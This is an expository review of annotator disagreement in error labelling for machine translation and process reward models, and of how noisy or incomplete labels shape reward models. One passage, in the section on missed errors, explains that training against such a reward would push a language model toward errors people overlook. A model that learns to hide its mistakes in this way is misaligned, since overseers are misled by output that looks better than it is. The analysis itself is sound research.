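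Different translation systems often make the same mistake when translating a sentence, so an annotator who judges several of the translations sees it more than once. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, found that professional translators who saw one translation at a time marked these shared errors with 27% consistency for Chinese–English and 45% for English–German. When they did mark the same words in both translations, they chose the same category and severity about nine times out of ten, so they were inconsistent mainly about whether to mark an error.

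Planting errors in translations is the clearest way to test whether annotators catch them, because these errors are not a matter of opinion. Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words, so that a sentence about postponing a meeting mentioned squirrels. MQM annotators marked the random words in 76% of cases and ESA annotators in 56%. But ESA annotators gave the damaged translation a lower score in 86% of cases, so some of them evidently noticed the problem without marking it.

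### Reviewing someone else's marks

Riley and colleagues had professional translators revise existing MQM marks on WMT23 news translations. The marks came from the reviewer, another translator or an automatic system, and the reviewers were not told which. The table gives their edits as a percentage of the existing marks, and each range covers the two language pairs.

| | Own marks | Another translator's marks | Automatic marks |
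|---|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 81–83% | 62–67% | 48% |
| Changed | 6–8% | 12–13% | 23–28% |
| Deleted | 10–11% | 21–25% | 25–29% |
| New marks added | 30–41% | 55–59% | 174–202% |

People mostly kept their own marks when shown them again, but the translators in the ESA study reproduced few of theirs when they annotated from scratch. Recognizing a marked error is easier than finding it again. Reviewers added more than twice as many marks to another translator's work as they deleted, so missed errors were more common than rejected marks. But a reviewer who deletes a fifth of a colleague's marks is disputing what counts as an error.

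*JuICE* (2026), a dataset of cultural and linguistic errors in answers written by language models, includes a similar review. Native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked 1,050 answers. Two people and two models (Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.1) marked each answer independently and explained every mark. Each person then checked the marks made by the other person and by both models. A mark stayed in the dataset only if every human checker accepted it.

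Checkers accepted 64% of another person's marks on American answers in English and 87% on answers in Bengali, with other countries and languages in between. Matters of interpretation, such as tone or an unfortunate association, made up 70% of the errors people found in the American answers and 36% in the Bengali ones. We would expect this pattern if the disagreement came from real ambiguity, since people rejected each other's marks most often where judging an error took the most interpretation.

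The same review turned up many missed errors. The dataset has about seven confirmed errors per answer, but people marked only 2.3 on average. Even if each of the two people averaged 2.3 and they never marked the same error, their accepted marks would make up less than half of the total. The models found the rest, which the native speakers accepted as errors once they saw them.

### What written reasons add

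Asking annotators to explain their marks helps to distinguish errors that others missed from ambiguous cases. One *JuICE* annotator objected to an answer that mentions a degree in environmental science at an Indonesian university, because the university offers no such bachelor's degree. Anyone can check that, so an annotator who didn't mark it probably missed it or didn't know. Another annotation concerns a story in which a Black man with a voice roughened by factory noise "didn't seem like the obvious choice for a tutor". The explanation given is that the sentence risks reinforcing a stereotype, though the author may have been describing other people's prejudice, so an annotator who left it unmarked may have read it just as carefully.

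Reasons also show whether two overlapping marks concern the same problem. In *JuICE*, a model compared the explanations of overlapping marks and merged the marks only if the explanations described the same error. The researchers checked 50 of its decisions and found them all valid. Overlap scores count two annotators as agreeing even when they object to the same words for different reasons.

Annotators can disagree about an error's category even when they don't have to find the error. Two people classified 191 *JuICE* errors, with the span and explanation already supplied, and reached a kappa of 0.59. Since missed errors can't explain this disagreement, either the category definitions overlap or some errors belong in more than one category.

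### How much do annotators miss?

A simple model links F1 to the share of errors that annotators find. Suppose a set of texts contains N errors, and each annotator finds each error with probability r and never marks anything else. Each annotator then marks about rN errors, and both mark about r²N of them, so

F1 = 2r²N / (rN + rN) = r

If each annotator independently finds an error with probability r, the chance that all k annotators miss it is (1 − r)ᵏ, so together they find an expected share of 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ of the errors.

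| F1 between two annotators | Found by one | Found by two | Found by three | Found by five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 51% | 66% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 88% | 97% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 91% | 97% | 99.8% |

An F1 of 0.5 is close to the best span agreement in the WMT23 data. If the model holds, one annotator at that level misses half of the errors and two together miss a quarter, even though neither marks anything that isn't an error.

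The model assumes that there is a definite set of errors, that annotators search independently and equally thoroughly, that every error is equally easy to find, and that two marks on the same error always count as a match. Each assumption fails to some degree.

Unequal thoroughness is the easiest cause of disagreement to handle. The share of annotator A's marks that B also made estimates how much B finds, and the reverse share estimates how much A finds. Kocmi and colleagues found that the dense WMT marks overlapped 93% of the ESA spans, while the ESA spans overlapped only 29% of the WMT marks. The WMT group may have found nearly everything while the ESA group missed most of it. The 93% may also be inflated, because the WMT group marked so much text that many overlaps could be accidental, and because the calculation counts a text with no marks to cover as fully covered. The ESA annotators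 may also have considered many of the WMT errors too small to mark.

False marks make F1 lower than r. If a share p of each annotator's marks are real errors, and the false ones never coincide, then

F1 = p × r

An F1 of 0.5 could then mean that each annotator finds 62.5% of the errors and that 80% of her marks are correct. Two annotators would together find 86% of the errors, but 27% of their combined marks would be false. In the extreme case, each annotator finds every error but half of her marks are false, which also gives an F1 of 0.5. F1 alone can't distinguish these cases, so a team needs someone to review the marks.

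The edits in the study by Riley and colleagues allow a rough estimate of r. A reviewer who searches as independently as a first annotator should add 1 − F1 new marks for each existing one, so additions of 55–59% imply an F1 of 0.41–0.45. If the marks that reviewers deleted were the false ones, p is 0.75–0.79, so r is about 0.55 and two translators together find about 80% of the errors. Both estimates would be too low if reviewers overlooked false marks, because the same F1 with a smaller p means a larger r.

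Differences in difficulty have the opposite effect, which is more dangerous because it makes annotators look more thorough than they are. Suppose each annotator finds 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, and there are equal numbers of each. F1 is 0.82. Assuming equal difficulty, we would estimate from this F1 that two annotators together find 97% of the errors, but they find only 59% because both miss most of the subtle ones. Shared false marks also make annotators look more thorough than they are. This may have happened in the hotel study, where careless workers seem to have marked the same hard-to-check facts.

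### A second look

If missed errors are the main problem, a second reading should raise agreement. Riley and colleagues compared revised marks from separate groups of translators, neither of which had seen the other's work. After revision, character F1 rose from 0.31–0.35 to 0.36–0.39, and the groups agreed on which translation was better, or that they tied, in 57–66% of cases, up from 53–58%.

The improvement is real but smaller than the omission model predicts. F1 rose by 10–22%, but it would have risen by more than a third if the reviewers had added errors that everyone was equally likely to find. Many of the added marks were therefore probably for subtle errors that the other group also missed, or debatable ones that it wouldn't have marked. A third or fourth reading would likely help even less. The revised marks also cover more text, which slightly raises the F1 expected by chance.

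### Showing two translations together

Song and colleagues tried to reduce inconsistency by displaying two translations of the same text side by side. The same three translators marked each text with and without the second translation. Annotators marked shared errors much more consistently:

| | One translation at a time | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, pairs shown together | 27% | 68% |
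| Chinese–English, other pairs | 27% | 47% |
| English–German, pairs shown together | 45% | 79% |
| English–German, other pairs | 46% | 64% |

In a side-by-side display, an annotator can copy an error mark from the left translation to the right one, even if the mark is wrong. But consistency also rose for pairs that the annotator hadn't seen together, so copying doesn't explain all of the increase. Song and colleagues reviewed 50 Chinese–English segments and found that many of the accuracy errors marked in the side-by-side display had not been marked before.

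Agreement between annotators improved less. Alpha for judgments of which translation was better rose from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese–English and from 0.23 to 0.36 for English–German. Both values are still far below the threshold for tentative conclusions, and they measure agreement on the better translation rather than on error spans. The comparison is also imperfect because the single-translation marks date from 2023 and the others from 2024, and because the researchers excluded the texts of one unusual Chinese–English annotator, which left 220 of 377 segments.

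Annotators who only chose the better translation, without marking errors, agreed about as well as with ordinary MQM (0.24 for both language pairs), at roughly two-thirds of the cost. This method suits a team that only needs a ranking, but it doesn't show where the errors are.

### Clearer rules and more knowledge

The best figures for revised instructions come from judgments of whole answers. In *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) had three experts judge whether a model's answer about an image was correct, and which of two answers was better. In pilot rounds, some annotators objected to details the image couldn't settle, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers revised the instructions to explain what counted as major errors and omissions, and asked annotators to look for those and ignore doubtful points.

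All three annotators then agreed on correctness in 75% of cases, up from 61%. For comparisons, the "rate of non-disagreement" rose from 0.63 to 0.75. Yasunaga and colleagues don't define this rate precisely. If it were the share of cases in which the three annotators didn't all give different answers, random choice among the three options would produce 0.78, so the actual definition is presumably stricter. Practice in the pilot rounds may have contributed to both gains.

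Telling annotators to ignore minor and doubtful errors would probably raise agreement on error spans too, but partly by removing the cases that cause disagreement, so the annotations would be less complete. A better rule settles a recurring dispute without discarding any errors, for example by specifying how many words of a badly ordered phrase to mark.

Few studies isolate the effect of expertise. Yasunaga and colleagues recruited specialists in 30 subjects at $250 an hour, and the ProcessBench researchers gave reference solutions to annotators who couldn't solve a problem. Neither team reports what agreement would have been without these measures. *Multimodal RewardBench* provides indirect evidence that knowledge matters. On its questions in mathematics and specialist subjects, experts found flawed reasoning in about 40% of the solutions that had reached the correct answer, flaws that someone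 able to check only the final answer would have missed.

### Suggestions from a model

In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had GPT-4 mark likely errors before annotation began. Professional translators then corrected these marks and gave each translation an overall score, as in ordinary ESA. They ended up with 1.6 error spans per segment, compared with 0.5 without GPT-4's marks. They took slightly less time per segment (52 seconds against 58) and less than half as long per error (31 seconds against 71).

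Agreement between two groups' overall scores rose from a correlation of 0.38 to 0.53, and agreement between scores calculated from their spans rose from 0.33 to 0.67. The second increase is hard to interpret because both groups started from the same suggestions, so their spans would have matched perfectly if nobody had edited anything. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge this bias and rely more on the overall scores, which the annotators assigned themselves. But the annotators had already seen the same suggested errors when they assigned those scores, so a false suggestion could lower both groups' scores together.

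*JuICE* raises a similar question, because checkers accepted 84–93% of the models' marks, a higher share than they accepted from other people. The models may have mostly marked mistakes that are easy to verify, or their explanations may have persuaded checkers to accept doubtful marks.

### Do suggestions create false agreement?

Zouhar and colleagues looked for signs that annotators were accepting suggestions without thinking:

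- **Editing over time.** Annotators edited as many suggestions at the end of the task as at the beginning, so they didn't grow more complacent. This can't rule out that they relied on the model from the start.
- **Errors that the model left unmarked.** Annotators marked 71% of the planted nonsense words, although the model hadn't. The ESA annotators without suggestions marked 56%. On the other hand, the annotators with suggestions lowered their score for the damaged translation less often (76% of cases against 86%).
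- **Trust after a mistake.** Annotators accepted 84% of the suggestions in the document just before a planted error that the model had missed, and 73% in the document just after it. They evidently noticed that the model was fallible.

These tests mostly concern errors that the model missed. To test anchoring to false marks, Riley and colleagues added major-error marks at random places that none of three human annotators had marked, then counted how many remained after revision. Reviewers kept 13% of them unchanged for Chinese–English and 25% for English–German, though the researchers had expected almost none. A few reviewers account for much of this, including one who kept 79%. The median reviewer kept 9% and 14%, respectively. Random false marks are easier to reject than a model's plausible ones, so anchoring in ordinary use could be stronger.

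Zouhar and colleagues also found that annotators left 88% of the segments without suggestions unmarked, and they take this as evidence that the model misses little. Riley and colleagues' results cast doubt on this conclusion. They used automatic marks from the same GPT-4 method and one other model, and reviewers added roughly two new marks for each existing one. How complete a model's suggestions look depends on how much annotators would have marked without them, so the 88% could reflect annotators' reliance on the model as much as the model's thoroughness.

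A better check compares AI-assisted marks with marks from people who saw no suggestions. Riley and colleagues did this, using as the reference a set of human marks that a person had revised. For one set of annotators, starting from automatic marks raised character F1 against the reference from 0.33 to 0.38 for Chinese–English and from 0.37 to 0.43 for English–German. For another set, F1 stayed at 0.34 for Chinese–English and rose from 0.38 to 0.40 for English–German. The suggestions helped people find errors that others confirmed independently, but these gains were much smaller than the rise in F1 from 0.33 to 0.67 between groups that had shared the same suggestions.

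Even useful suggestions can bias annotations in favour of particular systems. A GPT-4 translation system ranked first both under GPT-4's error suggestions and under the annotations people made by editing them. Zouhar and colleagues recommend using different models to translate and to suggest errors. They also advise against testing automatic metrics on such annotations, because the annotations are biased towards the metric that produced the suggestions.

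## What does disagreement do to the reward model trained on the labels?

When annotators disagree about where an error starts and ends, developers can train the reward model on longer units of text, where annotators agree more often. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, chose their units this way. Their annotators marked errors in answers that a small language model, T5-large, had written from supplied Wikipedia passages. Two people independently marked each of 300 answers. Their span boundaries rarely matched exactly, but they usually agreed on whether a longer unit contained an error:

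| Type of error | Unit | Agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Sub-sentence | 83% | 0.66 |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 92% | 0.82 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 0.60 |

Wu and colleagues report only the percentages. The kappa values assume that both annotators used each label as often as it occurs in the training data. Those frequencies leave out sentences whose only problem was irrelevance, which makes factual errors look more common than they were, so the kappa for facts is probably too high.

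The number of rewards an answer gets depends on the units in the table. Each sub-sentence (a stretch between commas or semicolons) gets a reward for relevance, each sentence gets one for factual accuracy, and the whole answer gets one for completeness. The relevance and factual accuracy rewards are +1 if the reward model predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one.

### Longer units hide some disagreements

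In the training data, a unit counts as wrong if any part of a marked span falls inside it, so small differences in span boundaries usually don't change the labels. In the running example, annotator A marked positions 10–30 and 60–70, and annotator B marked 15–30 and 80–90. The table divides that answer into equal segments.

| Segment length | Segments A flags | Segments B flags | Flagged by both | F1 |
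|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 characters | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 25 characters | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 50 characters | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Whole answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Character F1 for the same marks was 0.55. With 50-character segments, agreement is perfect, even though A and B flagged the second half for different errors. A's error there covers only ten characters, so the segment label also penalizes 40 characters that A considered correct. Longer units therefore raise agreement but locate errors less precisely, and Wu and colleagues don't compare several densities on this task to find the best compromise.

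They also deleted irrelevance marks shorter than five words before training, because they thought most of these marks carried little information or came from very careful or strict annotators. This resolves disagreements between strict and lenient annotators in favour of the lenient ones.

### How well did the rewards work?

The relevance model matched the annotators' labels on 69.6% of sub-sentences, and the factual model matched them on 77.8% of sentences. The completeness model picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time. A reward model trained on the same annotators' overall preferences picked the preferred answer 57.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the vagueness of overall judgments. The annotators also agreed less on preferences than on specific errors.

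Training T5-large against the three rewards raised the share of sentences that the factual reward model classified as error-free from 74.9% to 81.6%, compared with 78.1% after training on preferences. That model also supplied the training reward, but human evaluation of 200 answers showed the same pattern. Annotators preferred the overall quality of the fine-grained version in 30.5% of cases and that of the preference-trained version in 24.5%. If the two were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance nearly 30% of the time.

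Relevance, which had the lowest percent agreement, didn't improve (51.3% of sub-sentences before and after). Disagreement is probably not the main reason, because the figure rose to about 72% on development data when Wu and colleagues removed the factual reward. The relevance labels were therefore good enough to train on. The rewards conflict because background information makes an answer more complete but less direct.

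These results are from 2023 and were obtained with a model that was small even then. They show that span labels with poor boundary agreement can produce useful rewards, but they don't show how large the gain would be for a current model.

### What random disagreement costs

Suppose every unit has a true label, and each annotator independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

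agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

An agreement of 83% gives e = 0.094. A reward model that learned these labels perfectly would give a correct unit a 0.906 probability of being correct, and a wrong unit 0.094. Without noise, the gap between the two would be 1. With noise it is

1 − 2e = √(2 × agreement − 1)

which is 0.81 for 83% agreement, 0.84 for 85% and 0.92 for 92%.

Random mistakes narrow the gap between the scores of correct and wrong units but don't reverse it, and 0.5 is still the right dividing line. The main effect is that the smaller gap takes more labels to detect. If wrong units are about as common as correct ones, the number of labels needed grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2e)², where e is the rate at which each annotator mislabels units. That factor is about 1.5 at 83% agreement and 5 at 60%.

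Mistaken labels do the most damage on units that should be easy. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) derives their effect on the gradient, the signal that adjusts a model's weights during training. If an ideal model gives a step a probability q of being correct, the average squared size of the gradient is proportional to

(1 − 4e) × q(1 − q) + e

When the model predicts the true probability q that a step is correct, the mean squared difference between its prediction and the label is 0.25 at q = 0.5, with or without label noise. At q = 0.99, it is 0.01 without noise and 0.10 when a fraction e = 0.094 of the labels are flipped. The model should have almost nothing left to learn from such a nearly certain step, but the mistaken labels keep changing its weights.

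### Small mistakes add up over a solution

With e = 0.094, all the labels on a ten-step solution are right only 0.906¹⁰ = 37% of the time. First-error labels can also be skewed towards earlier steps. Suppose the first error is at step 6, and an annotator judges the steps in order until one seems wrong. She names step 6 in 55% of cases, an earlier step in 39%, and a later step or none in 6%. Late errors are therefore harder to label correctly than early ones, even if the annotator is equally careful throughout.

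The effect of noise also depends on how step scores are combined into a score for the whole solution. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, multiply the scores of all the steps. If a reward model has learned to give every correct step 0.906 and every wrong step 0.094, a flawless 30-step solution gets 0.052, while a five-step solution with one wrong step gets 0.063. The flawed solution scores higher because it is shorter. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, use the lowest step score instead, which would give the flawless solution 0.906 and the flawed one 0.094.

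### Missed errors don't cancel out

The calculation above assumes that annotators are as likely to flag correct text as to overlook an error. In practice they overlook more. For example, translators who reviewed a colleague's marks added more than twice as many as they deleted. Suppose annotators never flag correct text but find each real error with probability r, as in the omission model. A reward model that learns their labels perfectly then assigns a wrong sentence only a probability r of being wrong. If r is 0.3, even a sentence with an obvious mistake is more likely to be unmarked than marked, so a reward model that gives −1 only when an error is more likely than not would give +1 to every sentence.

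A developer can lower the cut-off, and the scores would still be in the right order if all errors were equally easy to miss. But if annotators find 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, the reward model learns to penalize subtle errors far less than obvious ones. Training against it would push a language model to replace obvious mistakes with ones that people overlook. This is worse than making no progress because the output looks better than it is.

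Percent agreement doesn't show how many errors the labels miss. If 10% of units are wrong and each annotator independently finds half of them, two annotators agree on 95% of units. Two annotators who each independently mislabel a random 2.6% of units also agree on 95%. Each annotator misses half of the errors in the first case but almost none in the second.

Annotation rules can also create missing labels. Wu and colleagues told annotators not to check irrelevant text for factual errors, so a sentence marked only as irrelevant may contain an unrecorded false claim. They left such sentences out when training the factual reward model, because treating them as correct would have trained it to score some false claims as correct. Labels are similarly missing after the first wrong step of a solution. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the position of that step as the usual training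 target, and Zhang, Zheng and colleagues removed every later step from their training data.

### More data doesn't settle a difference in standards

Suppose annotator A always marks awkward phrasing and annotator B never does, and each labels half of the data. The reward model learns that an awkward phrase has a 0.5 probability of being an error, which matches neither annotator's opinion. Ten times as many labels from the same two people would make the estimate more precise but leave it at 0.5. If A labels 80% of the texts, the estimate becomes 0.8, so the reward depends on how the project divided the work.

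If annotator A mostly labels answers from one language model and annotator B mostly labels answers from another, the reward model can learn to penalize the first model's style, including features A never objected to. Assigning texts at random prevents this, but someone still has to decide whether awkward phrasing should count as an error.

### Experiments with noisy step labels

No published experiment appears to have trained the same reward model on the same texts with human labels of varying agreement. The nearest evidence comes from step labels that researchers generate automatically by Monte Carlo estimation. A language model takes a solution up to a certain step and finishes it several times, often eight. A hard label marks the step as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, while a soft label is the share of continuations that do.

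Monte Carlo labels contain both kinds of mistake, because the model may fail after a correct step or recover from a wrong one. The hard rule makes the second mistake common, since it labels a step "correct" if at least one continuation succeeds. If the model recovers from a wrong step 20% of the time, the rule labels that step "correct" in 83% of cases when it uses eight continuations. The reward model then learns from labels that miss errors, as it does when human annotators overlook them.

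Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared step labels based on the success of model-generated continuations with the human labels in PRM800K. The two matched on 61–67% of steps, depending on the model that generated the continuations. Xie and colleagues then used a second model to find successful continuations that had explicitly corrected the step, and counted those as failures. This raised the match to 67–71%.

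Their main test was ProcessBench, where a reward model must find the first wrong step or recognize that there is none. F1 there is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones. For the type of labels used in training, the correction raised the match with human labels only from 66.5% to 69.3%, but ProcessBench F1 rose from 30.4 to 44.3. The correction targeted wrong steps labelled as correct, which probably explains the large effect. On school arithmetic, accuracy on flawed solutions rose from 33% to 56%, while accuracy on correct solutions barely changed.

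Using a reward model trained on the uncorrected labels gave worse results than using no reward model. When it picked the best of eight answers, its picks were right 71.5% of the time on average, compared with 72.7% for the language model's most likely answer.

Xie and colleagues also retrained the reward model several times, replacing a label with the model's own score whenever the two differed by more than a set amount. F1 reached 57.4 and the best-of-eight figure reached 75.9%. They argue that few labels were still wrong after the correction, so a strong conflict more likely meant a bad label than a bad prediction. But in their own comparison, about 30% of the corrected labels still didn't match human labels, which casts doubt on this argument. The method worked on these benchmarks, but it could overwrite correct labels for unusual errors that the model hasn't learned to recognize.

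Zhang, Zheng and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison, because they labelled the same 860,000 solutions both by Monte Carlo estimation and by asking a large language model to judge each step. The table adds results from the other two papers. All the reward models started from 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math models.

| Source | Training labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
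| Zhang, Zheng and colleagues | Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 |
| | Model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 |
| | Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 |
| Xie and colleagues | Monte Carlo | 128,000 | 30.4 |
| | Monte Carlo, corrected | 128,000 | 44.3 |
| | Corrected, then relabelled | 128,000 | 57.4 |
| Ding and colleagues | Monte Carlo with noise reduction | 101,000 | 56.8 |
| | Same, more data | 197,000 | 59.1 |

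Reward models trained on human labels did better than those trained on more than three times as many automatic Monte Carlo labels, so the extra labels didn't make up for their systematic mistakes. The advantage disappeared when the reward models chose the best of eight answers. Averaged over seven benchmarks, accuracy was 64.9% with human labels and 65.9% with Monte Carlo labels, both below the 66.2% from a majority vote among the eight answers.

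Average scores also don't show what kind of mistakes the reward models make. The model trained on the larger set from Ding and colleagues had a better F1 overall than the one trained on human labels, but on olympiad problems it recognized only 48% of correct solutions, against 87% for the other model. It found more errors (44% against 36%), partly because it was more likely to flag any solution as wrong.

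### Do probabilities make better targets?

If two of three annotators mark a sentence, a developer can train on the majority label, 1, or on the average, 0.67. With cross-entropy, the standard training loss, using the average is equivalent to keeping all three labels as separate examples, because the loss is linear in the label. Averaging keeps the minority vote, which is useful if the sentence is borderline, but if one annotator made a mistake, it also keeps part of that mistake.

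The published evidence on soft targets is mixed, and nearly all of it concerns Monte Carlo scores. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained on 3 million examples with hard and soft labels and found little difference between them, which they attribute to noise. After they removed the less reliable half of the data, hard labels were clearly better. Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, cite that result as a reason to use hard labels. *MM-PRM* (2025), which concerns mathematical problems with images, favors soft labels. It argues that a sound step in a difficult problem may get a low score, which a cut-off could turn into a wrong label.

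Ding and colleagues combined soft and hard labels. They found that when the model was good at a problem, the Monte Carlo labels usually placed the first error close to the real one, often slightly too late. They therefore used soft labels for steps within two of the apparent error and hard labels for earlier steps. They also divided each soft label by the model's success rate on the problem, capping the result at 1. If 3 of 8 continuations succeed and the model normally solves the problem half the time, the label is 0.375 / 0.5 = 0.75. This mixture worked better than using only hard labels or only soft labels. Without any noise reduction, the reward model soon overfitted the mistaken labels.

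These results don't show whether human votes make good soft targets. A vote judges the step directly, whereas a Monte Carlo score is the chance that a particular model will eventually solve the problem. Softening the labels near the boundary could suit human first-error labels that differ by a step or two. It wouldn't help with long agent runs. In one dataset of such runs, when annotators disagreed, their labels were usually more than 20 steps apart.

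### Majority votes and discarded items

Whether it helps to collect several labels per unit depends on the type of mistake annotators make. The table compares random label flips at 83% agreement with annotators who find 30% of errors and never flag correct text.

| Labels used for training | Random flips: wrong labels | Missed errors: real errors labelled as correct |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 9.4% | 70% |
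| Majority of three | 2.5% | 78% |
| Two annotators, disputed units dropped | 1.1% | 84% |
| Error if any of three marks it | 26% of correct units, almost no wrong ones | 34% |

Majority voting and discarding disputed units both work well against randomly flipped labels, but they make the labels worse when annotators miss most errors. Majority voting rejects a real error that only one of three annotators noticed. With two annotators, discarding disputed units removes the errors that only one found and keeps those that both missed. Counting every mark as an error works better when annotators miss most errors, provided someone checks the marks for false ones.

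Even when label errors are random flips, majority voting isn't always the best use of money. A project that can pay for three labels can label one text three times or three texts once. By the measure used above, (1 − 2e)² per labelled text, the three single labels are worth 3 × 0.66 = 1.98 and the majority label is worth 0.90. Single labels are therefore better for training if new texts are cheap, although some texts still have to be labelled twice to estimate e.

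Researchers often discard examples on which automatic labels disagree. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues kept only solutions where Monte Carlo estimation and a judging model placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the solutions remained, and a reward model trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. Gan, Zhang and colleagues require the two methods to agree on every step.

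That second rule favours short solutions. If the two methods agree on 90% of steps, 59% of five-step solutions survive but only 35% of ten-step ones. Discarding also removes the hardest cases, much as ProcessBench dropped solutions on which no three annotators agreed, so the reward model has the least training data for the cases where it would be most useful.

### Rewards from translation errors

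With translation errors, developers also have to turn severities into numbers. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) trained translation models with rewards from xCOMET, a model that marks error spans and their severity. Every word in a span gets the reward for that span's severity. They tried five sets of values for English to French and measured quality with COMET22, an automatic score.

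| Reward values | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| MQM | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| MQM reversed | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |
| Custom | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| Custom reversed | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |

Fine-tuning without rewards scored 86.01, so only the custom values improved on it. Ramos and colleagues recommend gradual changes between levels, because abrupt ones can destabilize training.

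The values also determine how much a severity dispute matters. With MQM values, relabeling a word from minor to major changes its value four times as much as relabeling it from correct to minor. With the custom values, the change from minor to major is half as large as the change from correct to minor. The custom values look safer because annotators in some translation datasets agree on severity about as often as expected by chance. But the experiment doesn't confirm that explanation, because reversed MQM values make severity disputes matter even less and gave the worst result.

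Ramos and colleagues compared a reward for each word with a single reward per translation, but they didn't vary the accuracy or consistency of the severity labels. In the human evaluation, the comparison depended on the annotator. On short texts, one translator gave the two methods 66.9 and 66.8, and the other gave them 56.1 and 57.6. The first scored the human reference translation 76.0 and the second 60.0. On a later set with longer texts, the word-level method averaged 2.3 points higher, with the clearest gains on the longest texts.

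### Can training tolerate loose boundaries?

Instead of making the units longer, developers can let the model decide which words in a marked span deserve the penalty. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, do this when they fine-tune translation models directly on human MQM marks, without a reward model. Their loss for an error span is

loss = −severity weight × log(1 − probability of the whole span)

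The model can lower this loss by making any part of the span less likely. The Spanish example from the translation studies, in which one annotator marked "sido" and another marked "había sido", shows why this helps. Suppose the model gives "había" a probability of 0.9 and "sido" 0.5, and treat each word as one token. The table shows how strongly the loss pushes against each word.

| | "había" (correct) | "sido" (wrong) |
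|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each word, only "sido" marked | 0 | 0.50 |
| Penalty on each word, both marked | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Penalty on the span, only "sido" marked | 0 | 0.50 |
| Penalty on the span, both marked | 0.08 | 0.41 |

A penalty on each word makes the longer mark penalize the correct word most, while a penalty on the whole span gives the two annotators' marks nearly the same effect. The span penalty has this benefit only if the model is already more confident of the correct word than of the wrong one. Disagreements about severity do as much harm as before, because the loss keeps MQM's weights for minor and major errors.

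Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues trained on about 28,000 English–German and 31,000 Chinese–English translations. Their method was significantly better than the alternatives for English–German, including one that used the same marks only to rank whole translations, and it was in the top group in every setting. The tolerance for loose boundaries follows from the formula, but they don't report testing it with different annotators' marks on the same texts. They also ignore correct text after the first error, because it continues from that error.

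### Relying less on disputed labels

Another response is to limit how much the disputed labels can affect. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a process reward model learns from a fifth of PRM800K's human step labels and from many solutions for which only the correctness of the final answer is known. For each step, it predicts the chance that the step breaks reasoning that was valid so far and the chance that it repairs an earlier error:

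chance of being valid now = chance valid before × (1 − break) + chance invalid before × repair

If the reasoning is valid with probability 0.95, and the next step has a 0.6 chance of breaking valid reasoning and a 0.1 chance of repairing invalid reasoning, the probability falls to 0.385. A following step with a break chance of 0.05 and a repair chance of 0.5 raises it to 0.67. The final-answer labels train the earlier predictions through this chain, so the model can learn about recovery even though PRM800K's annotators stopped at the first error. Gan, Zhou and colleagues report average improvements of 5.6% in guided search and 2.1% in reinforcement learning over the reward model that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues released, but they don't test whether the method works better with inconsistent human labels.

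Gan, Zhang and colleagues limit the influence of step scores when the reward model is in use. Their language model writes software tests, and it gets credit for individual steps only if the finished test exposes the bug and predicts the correct output. A mistaken step score can change which successful attempt gets more credit, but it can't make a failed attempt look successful. This method requires an outcome that a computer can check, which most long written answers don't have.

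### Modelling the annotators separately

None of these methods resolves a lasting difference in standards between annotators. To account for one, a developer can give the reward model the annotator's identity during training, so that it learns separate scores for A and B. In the example of awkward phrasing, it would learn 1 for A and 0 for B instead of 0.5 for both. The developer can then choose whose standard to apply, average the two explicitly, or withhold the penalty where the predicted scores for A and B disagree.

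This approach needs each annotator's labels, enough text from each person, and some texts that several people marked, so that the model can distinguish a strict annotator from a bad batch of answers. Many datasets fail at least one of these conditions. Wu and colleagues, for example, collected only one annotation for all but 300 of their answers. The approach also can't recover errors that every annotator missed, and it can treat carelessness as a standard. If an annotator skips the last paragraph of every answer, the model would predict a standard under which errors at the end don't count.

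## How should a model be scored when its human annotators disagree?

Researchers test a model that marks errors or judges steps by comparing its output with human labels. The agreement between two annotators is a baseline for the model's score, though researchers often treat it as the maximum. A model can exceed it by agreeing with each annotator more than the annotators agree with each other.

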